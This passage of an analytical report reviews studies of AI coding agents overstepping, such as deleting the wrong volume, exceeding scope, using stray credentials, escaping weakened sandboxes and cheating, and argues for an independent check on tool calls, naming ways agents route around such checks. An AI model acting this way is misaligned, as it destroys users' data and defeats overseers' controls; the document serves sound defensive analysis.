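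Comparisons within a collection have the same problem. Al Hasan and Biswas found that bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of their incidents, and they infer that permission to change things makes failure more likely. That is plausible, but the percentage doesn't establish it. If people use coding agents mostly for fixing bugs, most incidents will involve bug fixing even if it is no riskier than other tasks. Al Hasan and Biswas state that their percentages describe reported incidents, not failures per task.

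Kumar and colleagues warn against a similar inference from their own data. Harm occurred in 54% of the registry's records of fully autonomous systems and in 8% of those where a person had to approve the action. However, nearly all the records with approval are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. The collections still show which failures exist and therefore what to test.

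### UnderSpecBench: what agents do when the request leaves something out

Experiments can measure how often agents make these errors, at least on artificial tasks. Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench from 69 families of tasks in DevOps (developing and running software), including deleting stale code branches, restarting a deployment and silencing an alert. They based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool.

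They kept each task's environment the same and changed only the wording of the request, along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels. At the clearest, the user fully states the action. Higher levels remove context and add hints that the system is in production.
- Target certainty also has four levels. At the clearest, the user gives the object's full, unique name. At the vaguest, a phrase such as "the old one" fits several objects.
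- Blast radius has two levels, the contained setting and the shared or production setting described earlier.

This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts in total. The authors wrote the most explicit version of each task by hand and produced the rest by swapping phrases. The axes correspond to the action, the object and the environment, three of the four things that an access-control model from the US standards agency NIST uses to decide whether to allow a request. The fourth, who is asking, stayed the same.

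A program scored each run by comparing the environment before and after, so an agent couldn't improve its score by claiming to have succeeded. Each task had a predefined list of the objects that the agent should change and those it should leave alone. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action, hit no wrong target and stayed within scope. It counted as an overstep if the agent hit a wrong target or exceeded the scope.

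The authors tested five combinations of harness and model. OpenCode is a harness that works with models from many companies. The table's last column gives oversteps as a share of the runs in which the agent acted.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep among acted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
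| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

The paper's abstract reports that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of "runs", but these figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 ties for the lowest overstep rate when only runs with actions are counted, but it has the highest rate across all runs because it acts so often. The rate across all runs is the one needed to judge how often a vague request leads to damage.

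**Vague targets did the most harm.** Among runs where the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the target was fully named to 8.6% when it was vaguest. Wrong targets rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, and excess scope from 31.4% to 87.0%. Vague intent mattered less, because an agent with a clear target can often work out what the user wants done to it. Safe success fell from 50.9% to 29.4% as the intent became vaguer.

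Part of the drop to 8.6% comes from the study's design, because an agent that guesses will often be wrong when several objects fit "the old one" and only one is right. It is more telling that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was vaguest, compared with 70.9% when it was fully named. Multiplying these rates by the share of those runs in which agents overstepped means they did so in roughly 23% of all runs when the target was fully named and 54% when it was vaguest.

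The two errors usually occurred together. At the vaguest level, 75.1% of acted runs hit a wrong target, 87.0% exceeded the scope, and 91.4% overstepped in some way, so about 71% must have had both errors. Only about 4% hit a wrong target without also exceeding the scope. This is probably partly because Ji and colleagues' explanation of excess scope includes crossing into another owner's resources, which can also count as a wrong target. UnderSpecBench is therefore a much better measure of how often agents overstep than of how often each error happens by itself.

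**Agents' behavior hardly changed with the blast radius.** They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. When they acted, they succeeded safely in 42.4% of runs on contained systems and 43.0% on shared or production ones.

Agents may have responded to danger somewhat more than this result suggests, but the response was small at best. The combined figures give more weight to DeepSeek-v4, whose action rate barely moved, from 83.1% to 83.0%. With equal weight for all five configurations, the average falls from 58.0% to 55.9%, and OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini drops by five points. The intent axis also contains production-like hints, and the action rate fell from 72.3% to 58.5% as requests moved along it, perhaps partly because agents were reacting to those hints.

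When agents didn't act, they rarely refused outright. Refusals made up at most 2.5% of runs in any configuration. Haiku 4.5 asked the user a question in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, whereas DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex but only 10.5% under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, but they didn't test this. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, which makes sense because it is easy to ask which of two volumes the user means. A larger blast radius didn't have the same effect.

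### Bounded objects and shared control planes

Ji and colleagues also sorted the tasks by what the agent had to change. Some tasks change a bounded object, such as a single code branch or build file. Others go through a shared control plane, such as routing or alert rules.

Excess scope was much more common on shared control planes. It occurred in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the seven kinds of bounded object. Safe success was 16.6% and 12.6% on the two shared kinds, compared with 24% to 35% on bounded objects. For example, an agent asked to silence one known alert from a test system might edit a rule that covers all systems, which would also silence warnings that production depends on.

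This explanation is convincing, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the results for vague targets, where the task stayed the same and only its wording changed. Here the tasks differ, as do their tools and the authors' judgement of the minimum scope. Agents used the real version-control program for code branches, but imitations of heavy services such as Kubernetes, which runs applications across many servers. The infrastructure figure also rests on few tasks. The paper's task list contains seven infrastructure families, while its limitations section mentions only three. Either way, the 77.2% indicates where the danger lies but is not a reliable estimate for real infrastructure.

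All of UnderSpecBench's results call for similar caution. UnderSpecBench switched off confirmation, so no person could stop an action. It describes the rates as a lower-bound stress test of autonomous execution, but rates in practice would presumably be lower when a person reviews actions and stops some of the errors. The containers also lacked the background knowledge that helps an employee work out which server "the old one" is. Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 weren't the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model might guess better or ask more often, but UnderSpecBench doesn't show whether it would.

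### Unrequested actions when the task is clear

Qu and colleagues, whose definition of overeager actions appeared earlier, tested whether agents add steps that nobody asked for when the task is easy to understand. They ran about 7,500 trials of 500 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last, .env.old, is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted .env.old. They also removed the rubbish, so an ordinary test of task completion would have passed them.

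A test can also hide this behaviour by describing the limits too clearly. In the same paper, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios when the prompt stated what the user had authorised. Removing only that statement raised the rate to 17.1%. A benchmark that spells out every boundary measures whether agents follow explicit limits, which many real users never write down.

Qu, Liu and colleagues followed this with the SNARE experiments, 10,000 runs of harmless requests across 20 combinations of harness and model. Agents took unrequested actions in 19.51% of runs. The lowest rate was 4.80%, for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the highest was 57.20%, for the OpenHands harness with the GLM-5 model. The harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation and the model for 21%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two.

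SNARE's one-in-five rate comes from tests designed to provoke unrequested actions, so users shouldn't expect the same rate. After each round, the software directs more runs towards the kinds of scenario that have already caused such actions. It also adds small pressures to the prompts and files. The paper therefore calls its figures elicitation rates. The figures also include every unrequested addition or removal of a file, even some that a user might have been happy with.

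The two studies also got very different results for OpenHands. It had the lowest rates of any harness in the earlier study, 0.2% to 4.5%, and the highest average in SNARE, 36.16%. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in the earlier study and 42.8% in SNARE. The stricter file count and the search for troublesome scenarios probably explain much of the difference. Both studies are evidence that the harness matters, but neither ranks harnesses reliably.

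How often agents delete the wrong files also depends on the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing code, managing files and running programs. When writing code, GPT-5 in the smolagents harness never deleted a file it hadn't been asked to delete, but it did so in 24% of the file-management tasks, which included deleting one named file and moving code between files. In the OpenHands harness, the same model's rates were zero and 16.5%. Agents seem to delete the wrong things mainly when their work already involves deleting and moving, as a cleanup of old cloud resources does. Most of the models in the study were old by late 2026.

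*InfraBench* (2026) is closer to production work because its agents operate running infrastructure. Its findings cover 27 actions in 16 logged trials, including destructive file changes and bypassed privileges. But the logs are too incomplete to compare agents.

The most recent results come from Dhuri, who ran Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-6.1-sol and other models in October 2026 with permission prompts switched off. Dhuri tested three agents in mock services and repositories that contained temptations, such as an expired credential beside a working token with broad access, or a destructive administrative command within reach. A filter in front of the mock services blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Agents attempted one in only 5 of 90 steps, and all five involved OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In all five runs where the repository contained no rules file, that agent also used the token it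 had found. In 60 other runs without the filter, agents crossed a boundary four times, and Codex CLI did so in two of those cases.

These rates are far below those in UnderSpecBench, and newer models may be part of the reason. But Dhuri's tasks also stated the required behaviour in detail, so agents didn't have to guess which object the user meant, and guessing caused most of the trouble in UnderSpecBench. The samples are also small. The two agents that made no attempt behind the filter had 60 steps between them, so their true rate could still be about 5%, which would be far too high for an agent that makes hundreds of changes a week.

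## What written instructions and unit tests can and cannot prevent

Three common safeguards act before an agent proposes a call. Developers train the model to avoid destructive actions, companies and users write instructions for it, and engineers test the code for its tools. Training and instructions make a harmful call less likely, and tests find faults in the tools. But none of these safeguards stops the harness from running a correctly formed call that names the wrong volume.

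### The case for training and instructions

Training and instructions can cover situations that nobody planned for. Suppose the company with the two volumes has a fixed rule that agents may delete anything labelled as staging. While investigating a bug, a colleague copied some orders to vol-41, and the bug has since damaged the originals. The rule still permits deleting vol-41, but an agent that has read the colleague's notes could work out that the user wouldn't want this, and ask first.

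Instructions also give the agent facts that no tool description contains, such as the task's purpose and the limits of the agent's authority. In the paired scenarios by Qu and colleagues, stating what the user had authorised was enough to stop Claude Code from overstepping.

All Things How cites another example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model. Anthropic measured how often several models cheated on a set of tasks, with and without an instruction against cheating. The instruction reduced Opus 4.7's rate from 45.0% to 12.5%, but Opus 4.6's rate fell only from 45.0% to 37.5%. A company that changes models therefore can't assume that its instructions will work as well as before.

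The largest effect comes from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Lee and Lee's account of the report, the production harness and system prompt together can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in tests. This reduction can't be attributed to the written prompt alone, because the harness is software that surrounds the model.

### Developers' scores for avoiding destructive actions

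Newer models also do much better than older ones in their developers' own tests. The most relevant scores come from Anthropic's "destructive production" evaluation and are listed in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has also tested whether models use credentials or files outside their sandbox, the closed environment they are supposed to work in. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results from more than 1,800 scenarios. In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible.

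| Test | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, destructive actions in production | Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| | Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, use of credentials or files outside a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 | 39% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| OpenAI, going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% |
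| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

OpenAI also says Astra is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data, in realistic browsing and office settings. Given these results, the older models in many published experiments probably overstep more often than the newest ones would.

Progress hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic called reckless and destructive actions "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of behaviour. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, a better-worded rule might not have helped, because the model already had the information that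 the actions were out of bounds.

These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary work. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping it, so a normal task should produce far fewer violations. The sandbox and scope tests also mainly measure whether models exceed their authority. A model could score 0% on both and still delete vol-42 because it mistakenly believes that the volume holds the test database. As with Dhuri's small samples, a score of 0% means little without the number of cases tested.

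Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic scored transcripts from its automated behavioural audit for signs that a model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It also points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic accepts that the awareness makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The low scores are good news, but a company can't use them as the error rate of its own agent.

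### How small error rates add up

Training and instructions lower the probability of a forbidden call but don't make it impossible, as the deletion during SaaStr's code freeze illustrated. Even a very low error rate matters if an agent makes many calls. Let p be the probability that one call does harm and n the number of calls. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one harmful call is

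1 − (1 − p)^n.

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time (p = 0.001) has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of doing harm at least once in n = 1,000 calls. To reduce that chance to 1%, the company would need an error rate of about one in 100,000. Showing by testing alone that an agent is that reliable would take roughly 300,000 calls without a failure.

The value of p here is illustrative, not measured. The count n should include only calls that could do damage. An agent that reads a thousand files and deletes one volume has made one risky call, assuming the reads are harmless.

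Errors often aren't independent, because one wrong entry in a list of volumes can mislead an agent many times. Suppose the 1,000 calls consist of 100 tasks with ten calls each. The agent misunderstands one task in a thousand and gets all ten calls wrong, and it gets every call right in the other tasks. The error rate per call is still 0.001, and the expected number of harmful calls is still one. But the probability of any harm falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, because the wrong calls come in groups of ten.

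This kind of clustering appears in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), where an agent running OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks five times each. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded all five times on about 0.2% of tasks. It did so on 8.0%, so some tasks were much easier for it than others.

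Prompt injection shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, in which a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the figure rose to 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been practically 100%. The formula therefore overstates the risk in cases like this, but repetition still raised the success rate more than fourfold. Clustering also helps a company little if it doesn't know which of its tasks are hard.

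### Rules in the prompt compared with removing the tool

Lee and Lee cite a comparison of ways to keep agents from using unauthorised tools. In their summary, agents called such tools in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases under "prompt-only control" and in 4.0% to 37.0% when the prompt included an allowlist, a list of the only tools they may use. Filtering out the unauthorised tools reduced the rate to 0%.

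The figures come from *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), but the first label is wrong. The rates of 48.5% to 68.5% are for models that received no guidance about which tools they were allowed to use. The error probably comes from the abstract, which gives roughly this range and adds "even when explicitly instructed not to". According to the method section, only the models with the allowlist received such an instruction.

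Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use another department's tool. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent for an urgent $5,000 refund. Each model was given between 71 and 182 tools, only some of them authorised. In the allowlist condition, the prompt listed every authorised tool and prohibited all others, however the task was worded. In the last condition, a proxy, a program between the model and the tools, removed the unauthorised tools from the list before it reached the model.

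| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist helped Llama a great deal and Qwen very little, so its effect is hard to predict without testing each model. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool every time, so they couldn't decline or ask a question. In a separate test, Uppala let the models call no tool and gave them 100 requests that their authorised tools couldn't fulfil. With the rules in the prompt, Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These requests differed from the tempting ones, but the results suggest that Haiku's 11.5% rate is partly due to the forced choice.

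The 0% in the last column follows from the proxy's design and doesn't measure how the three models behave. The model's list of tools doesn't include a refund tool, but the model might still invent the tool's name or copy it from planted text. The proxy therefore checks each call again on arrival and refuses any tool outside the agent's permissions. This would work with any model, provided that the proxy and its record of permissions are correct.

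Removing a tool is an excellent protection when the agent never needs it. An agent that writes sales reports, for example, has no use for `delete_volume`. But an agent that is supposed to delete vol-41 needs the tool, and can then use it to delete vol-42 too. A company also can't remove deletion from a shell tool, because a shell tool runs any command.

Lee and Lee found a related limit in their experiments with confidential fields in trade documents. Information leaked in 56 of 219 adversarial trials with rules in the prompt, and in 54 with a filtered tool list. Filtering presumably made little difference because a permitted tool could still return the confidential fields. In another comparison, protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the prompt stated the duty to remove them, and in none of 105 when software enforced that duty on the tool call. However, the software protected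 only the fields it was configured to protect, and confidential values elsewhere got through in all seven cases tested.

### Microsoft's test of instructions alone

Microsoft published one figure for the same weakness in a blog post from April 2026, according to the post's closing note. Its staff ran 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, with safety instructions as the only protection. They reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%, explaining that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded.

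On that reading, 12 of the 45 attacks worked. With so few cases, the true rate for similar attacks could plausibly be from about 16% to 41%. The post doesn't name the model, so the figure is hard to compare with Uppala's, where the best and worst models with an allowlist were 33 percentage points apart. The prompts also covered a broad set of security risks for agents, so the result doesn't measure how often agents delete things by accident.

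Microsoft has an interest in the result because it wants developers to adopt its Agent Governance Toolkit, which the post introduces. The toolkit is free and open source, and it checks tool calls against written policies. According to the blog SimpMusic, the toolkit's documentation compares the 26.67% with a violation rate of 0.00% under Microsoft's own enforcement. A perfect score on Microsoft's own 60 prompts is weak evidence that the toolkit would stop attacks or mistakes the company didn't think of. Microsoft's more modest conclusion, that nobody should treat instruction-following alone as a security boundary, is sound and doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

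### What a unit test of delete_volume proves

A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself and compares the result with what its author expected. Engineers usually replace the cloud provider with a simulated service, so that the test runs quickly and can't delete anything real. A test of `delete_volume` might look like this:

```
cloud = SimulatedCloud(volumes=["vol-41", "vol-42"])
delete_volume("vol-41", cloud)
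assert cloud.deleted == ["vol-41"]
```

The test passes only if the tool deleted vol-41 and nothing else. It would catch a tool that sends the identifier in the wrong field or ignores it and deletes every detached volume. Code like this normally gives the same result for the same input, so engineers can rerun the test after every change and rely on the outcome. If the tool is supposed to refuse to delete production volumes, another unit test can confirm that it does.

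However, the test's author chose "vol-41". In real use the model chooses the argument, and the test doesn't check that choice. When the agent passes "vol-42", the tool produces a well-formed request to delete that volume, and the orders are lost. More unit tests of the tool wouldn't prevent this, because the tool is working correctly.

Reddy and colleagues observed the same gap in their airline tasks. The tool that cancels a booking may check only that the reservation exists, and then cancel it even if the airline's rules forbid cancelling that fare. Those rules are in a document the model is told to follow. In 78% of the failed runs with gpt-4o-mini, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. Some of those failures may have been omissions rather than forbidden changes, but every tool could have passed its unit tests while the agent cancelled bookings it should have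 left alone.

The tasks were chosen because they lead agents into violations, and gpt-4o-mini is an old, cheap model. The newer gpt-5.2 did better, succeeding in 61.2% of runs. But checks added to its tool calls refused at least one call in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those refusals may have been false alarms.

### What integration and staging tests add

An integration test runs several parts together, such as the harness, the tool and the provider's real interface, usually in an account that contains nothing valuable. It can reveal behavior that a simulated service doesn't reproduce. For example, it could show that a deletion through the API takes effect at once and makes the volume's backups unavailable, which Crane learned only from the accident at PocketOS. But if an engineer supplies the volume's identifier, the test doesn't check the agent's choice of volume.

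A staging test can catch an agent choosing the wrong resource, because it runs the whole system, including the model, on a copy of production. Engineers could create two volumes with similar names, ask the agent to remove the old test database, and see which volume it deletes. They would have to repeat the test many times, because an agent as inconsistent as the one in the airline tasks would often pass a single trial of a task that it later fails.

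Staging also lacks many of the conditions that cause agents to make mistakes in production, unless someone reproduces them. At DataTalks.Club, the deletion depended on an old state file from another computer, and few engineers would think of including one in a test. Staging must also be truly separate from production. The PocketOS agent was working on a task in staging when it deleted the production volume, so a staging test with the same credential could have caused the same deletion.

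### Why the check itself needs tests

A tool-call check is another program that can be wrong. If it follows fixed rules, unit tests suit it much better than they suit the agent's judgement, because the check's input is the proposed call, which an engineer can write directly into a test. One test can confirm that the check refuses `delete_volume("vol-42")`, and another that it allows `delete_volume("vol-41")`. Both tests are necessary because a check that refuses everything would pass the first.

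Wrong refusals are a practical problem. Reddy and colleagues audited their checks separately and found that one was right in all 161 of its refusals, while another was right in only 5% of its refusals. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes how such errors arise. A server that checks only ownership will reject a request to read someone else's calendar note, even if the user has permission to read it.

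Engineers need to test the check by submitting forbidden calls directly. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* points out that a live model may never attempt a given injection, so a test that relies on the model can pass without the check blocking anything.

The company also needs to test what happens when the check breaks. Reddy and colleagues designed theirs to let a call through if the check crashed, which avoids needless refusals but would be dangerous for deletions. A test could cut the check off from the inventory of volumes and see whether `delete_volume("vol-42")` still runs. A unit test with a simulated inventory can't show whether vol-42 is correctly labelled as production in the real one. To find that out, the company has to compare the real inventory with the disks themselves.

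## The argument for a check between the agent and the system

Training, instructions and tests all do their work before any particular call exists. The last chance to prevent damage comes when the agent has produced a call that hasn't yet taken effect. The argument for putting a check there has five premises:

1. An agent damages a live system only through an operation that the system executes.
2. Every operation that the agent can cause passes through the check first.
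3. At that point the operation, its target and its caller are concrete enough to judge.
4. The verdict doesn't depend on the acting model's judgement.
5. Wrong refusals cost less than the damage that the check prevents.

If the first four premises are true, no damaging operation can run until something other than the agent has had a proper chance to stop it. The fifth determines whether that protection outweighs its drawbacks. Each premise is true only of some setups, so a company has to test the argument against its own tools and credentials.

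### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of such a check is much older than AI agents. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel worried about a user who had legitimate access and could write programs. It recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

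The panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson measured GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this limit whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

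Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) called the second requirement complete mediation, meaning the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. It also recommended refusing access by default, because a mistake in a rule that grants permission usually causes a refusal, which someone soon notices. A mistake in a rule that forbids access usually lets it through, and nobody may notice for a long time.

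*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies Anderson's design to tool calls. The monitor intercepts a proposed call t while the system is in state s, and predicts the state that the call would produce:

s′ = Δ(s, t)

If the policy forbids s′, the monitor blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent, which can then try something else. Otherwise the tool runs. For `delete_volume("vol-42")`, s′ would be a system without the customers' orders. The prediction's accuracy depends on Δ, the description of what each tool does. If Δ omits that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, the monitor may approve a deletion because it wrongly predicts that the backups will remain.

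### Damage that needs no call

The first premise is nearly true by definition for deletions and configuration changes, but agents can also do harm without executing anything. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. If he had believed this false statement and abandoned the project, he would have lost his data, and a check on tool calls would not have prevented the loss.

Omissions are a more serious exception. Suppose a company relies on an agent to enlarge a database's disk before it fills up. If the agent does nothing, the database stops. An ordinary disk-space alarm is a better remedy than a tool-call check, which could cause the same failure by wrongly refusing the call that enlarges the disk. The argument therefore supports using checks to protect against harmful actions, but a company that depends on an agent to keep something running also needs other precautions.

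### Routes around the check

The second premise is the hardest to satisfy. An agent that has both a `delete_volume` tool and a shell can use the tool or write a short script that sends the same request to the cloud provider. A check on the shell receives only the command that starts the script, such as `python cleanup.py`.

Anderson's panel had seen an early form of this problem. It thought a secure system for answering database queries was feasible on existing machines, as long as users had only the query facilities and couldn't use them for general programming. An agent with a shell can do general programming, so it doesn't meet that condition.

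An agent can bypass a check if it finds a second credential, like the token that the PocketOS agent found. If a company puts a check in front of a dedicated volume tool, the agent can use that credential to send a request straight to the provider's API instead.

People who build these checks acknowledge gaps in their coverage. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a check that modifies the software an agent uses to communicate with its model, so that each tool call goes to a gateway before it runs. It excludes calls made outside the modified software. *Agenra* (2026) enforces its boundary inside a Python program and doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies in detail how a check should make and record its decision, but leaves it to each deployment to ensure that every route passes through the check.

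*Governed MCP* (2026) is a rare case where someone counted the paths. It puts the check in the operating system's kernel, and its first version claimed that the check covered all 123 paths. A later count found that it covered 43 of 59, and the author withdrew the claim. Some of the other 16 may be harmless, but the author lists six unchecked paths among the requests that ordinary programs make to the operating system. If the designer of a check can be this wrong about its coverage, a company shouldn't assume complete coverage without making its own list of paths.

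The best reply is to close the other routes instead of trying to watch them all. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems in which an intermediary keeps the service credentials and carries out the operations it has approved. The agent can still write `cleanup.py`, but the script has no credentials, so the provider refuses its request. This works only if the agent can't find credentials elsewhere.

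Incomplete coverage also does less harm against honest mistakes than against attacks. An agent that has confused two volumes has no reason to avoid the tool it was given, so a check on that tool will probably receive the call. But if the check refuses the call, the agent might try to work around the refusal, as the agent at PocketOS tried to work around the credential error that began the trouble there.

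### Whether the call is concrete enough to judge

A call at the tool boundary is much less vague than the request behind it. The user may have written "the old one", but `delete_volume` needs an identifier, so the agent has to pick a volume. Wu and colleagues require the check to judge the final call, with every parameter filled in, because it can differ from the plan someone approved earlier. This happened when Grigorev agreed to a cleaner way of removing duplicates.

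The check has to examine a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of `scale(deployment, 0)`. Engineers routinely use `scale` to set how many copies of an application run, but setting the number to 0 switches the application off. A rule that only allows or forbids `scale` would have to permit this shutdown or block all the ordinary uses.

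But a complete call, such as `delete_volume("vol-42")` or `terraform destroy`, may still not show what it will affect. A check can look up what the identifier refers to before deciding whether to allow the call. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that finds the object behind a request, decides whether to allow the request, and then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object. For Terraform, the check could read a saved plan.

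A lookup makes the check depend on the accuracy of its source. If the company's inventory wrongly lists vol-42 as staging, even a correctly programmed check will let the deletion through. *Agenra* concedes that if a directory returns a wrong address, the monitor will correctly apply its rule to the wrong address. The monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

Some harm comes from a series of calls that are each permitted. Suppose a policy lets an agent reduce a service's capacity by up to 10% of its current level per call, and the agent makes seven 10% cuts. Each cut is within the limit, but the service ends up with 0.9^7, or about 48%, of its original capacity. Lee and Lee list this kind of harm among the threats that their design doesn't address, and they think it probably matters most, since a planning agent breaks a goal into permitted steps. A check needs a record of earlier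 calls to catch it.

The third premise therefore holds for a single destructive operation when the check can accurately look up the target, though the lookup does not show what the user wants.

### Keeping the verdict independent of the agent

Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can then defeat it. The same reasoning supports separating the check from the agent, so that the agent's decision to make the call is one key and the check's approval is the other.

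The benefit of a check depends on the agent and the check failing for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent picks the wrong volume in 1% of deletions and the check misses 5% of wrong volumes. If these errors are independent, the wrong volume gets deleted in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of cases. If both rely on the same faulty inventory, the check may approve all of the agent's mistakes, which would bring the rate back to 1%. This is a good reason to give the check its own source of facts.

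The agent can also influence the check through the information it supplies. A check often depends on the purpose of a call, and the easiest way to get that is to ask the agent. An agent that has confused the volumes will mistakenly explain that it is deleting an old test database. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) treats such an explanation as an unverified claim. The check compares the tool, effect and evidence that the agent declares with the application's own records, and a persuasive explanation can't get a call approved if the ordinary rules would refuse it. Here the check would reject the explanation because the records describe vol-42 as the production volume.

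The agent must not be able to change those records either. Lee and Lee tested 90 small edits to a data-sharing agreement, six of which changed only how the system classified a field and left the policy text the same. All six changed what the system authorised, but a program that reviewed changes to the policy text passed them all. Similarly, an agent that may edit tags could relabel vol-42 as staging during a routine tidy-up, and the rule protecting production volumes would no longer apply to it. Lee and Lee propose that an agent may draft the rules and classifications that bind it, but only a person may put them into force.

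The fourth premise can therefore hold, but only if the check runs as a separate program and uses facts that the agent didn't supply and can't alter.

### What a wrong refusal costs

A check that holds a harmless call wastes someone's time. Let p be the probability that a call does harm if it runs, L the loss in that case and c the cost of holding the call for review. Letting the call run costs p × L on average, so the company should hold it if

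p × L > c.

Suppose that one deletion in 500 removes the wrong volume (p = 0.002), that losing the orders would cost L = $500,000, and that a review takes c = $5 of an engineer's time. The expected loss from each unreviewed deletion is then p × L = $1,000, which is 200 times the cost of a review.

The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches a fraction r of mistakes, the company should hold the call when r × p × L > c. Even with r = 0.5, the expected saving per call is $500, far above $5.

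If the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours and anyone can restore them, a wrong deletion costs perhaps $200 in interruption and staff time. With the same p, the expected loss is $0.40, which is less than the $5 cost of a review, so the company should let the call run. At this error rate, a review pays for itself only when the possible loss exceeds $2,500.

Nobody has measured p for agents in ordinary production work, but the company can apply the rule without an exact value. For the irreversible deletion, it should hold the call whenever p is greater than 5 ÷ 500,000, or one in 100,000, so it needs only to judge whether the risk is above that level. A small firm has another reason to hold the call, because a loss of $500,000 might close it and an average doesn't reflect that.

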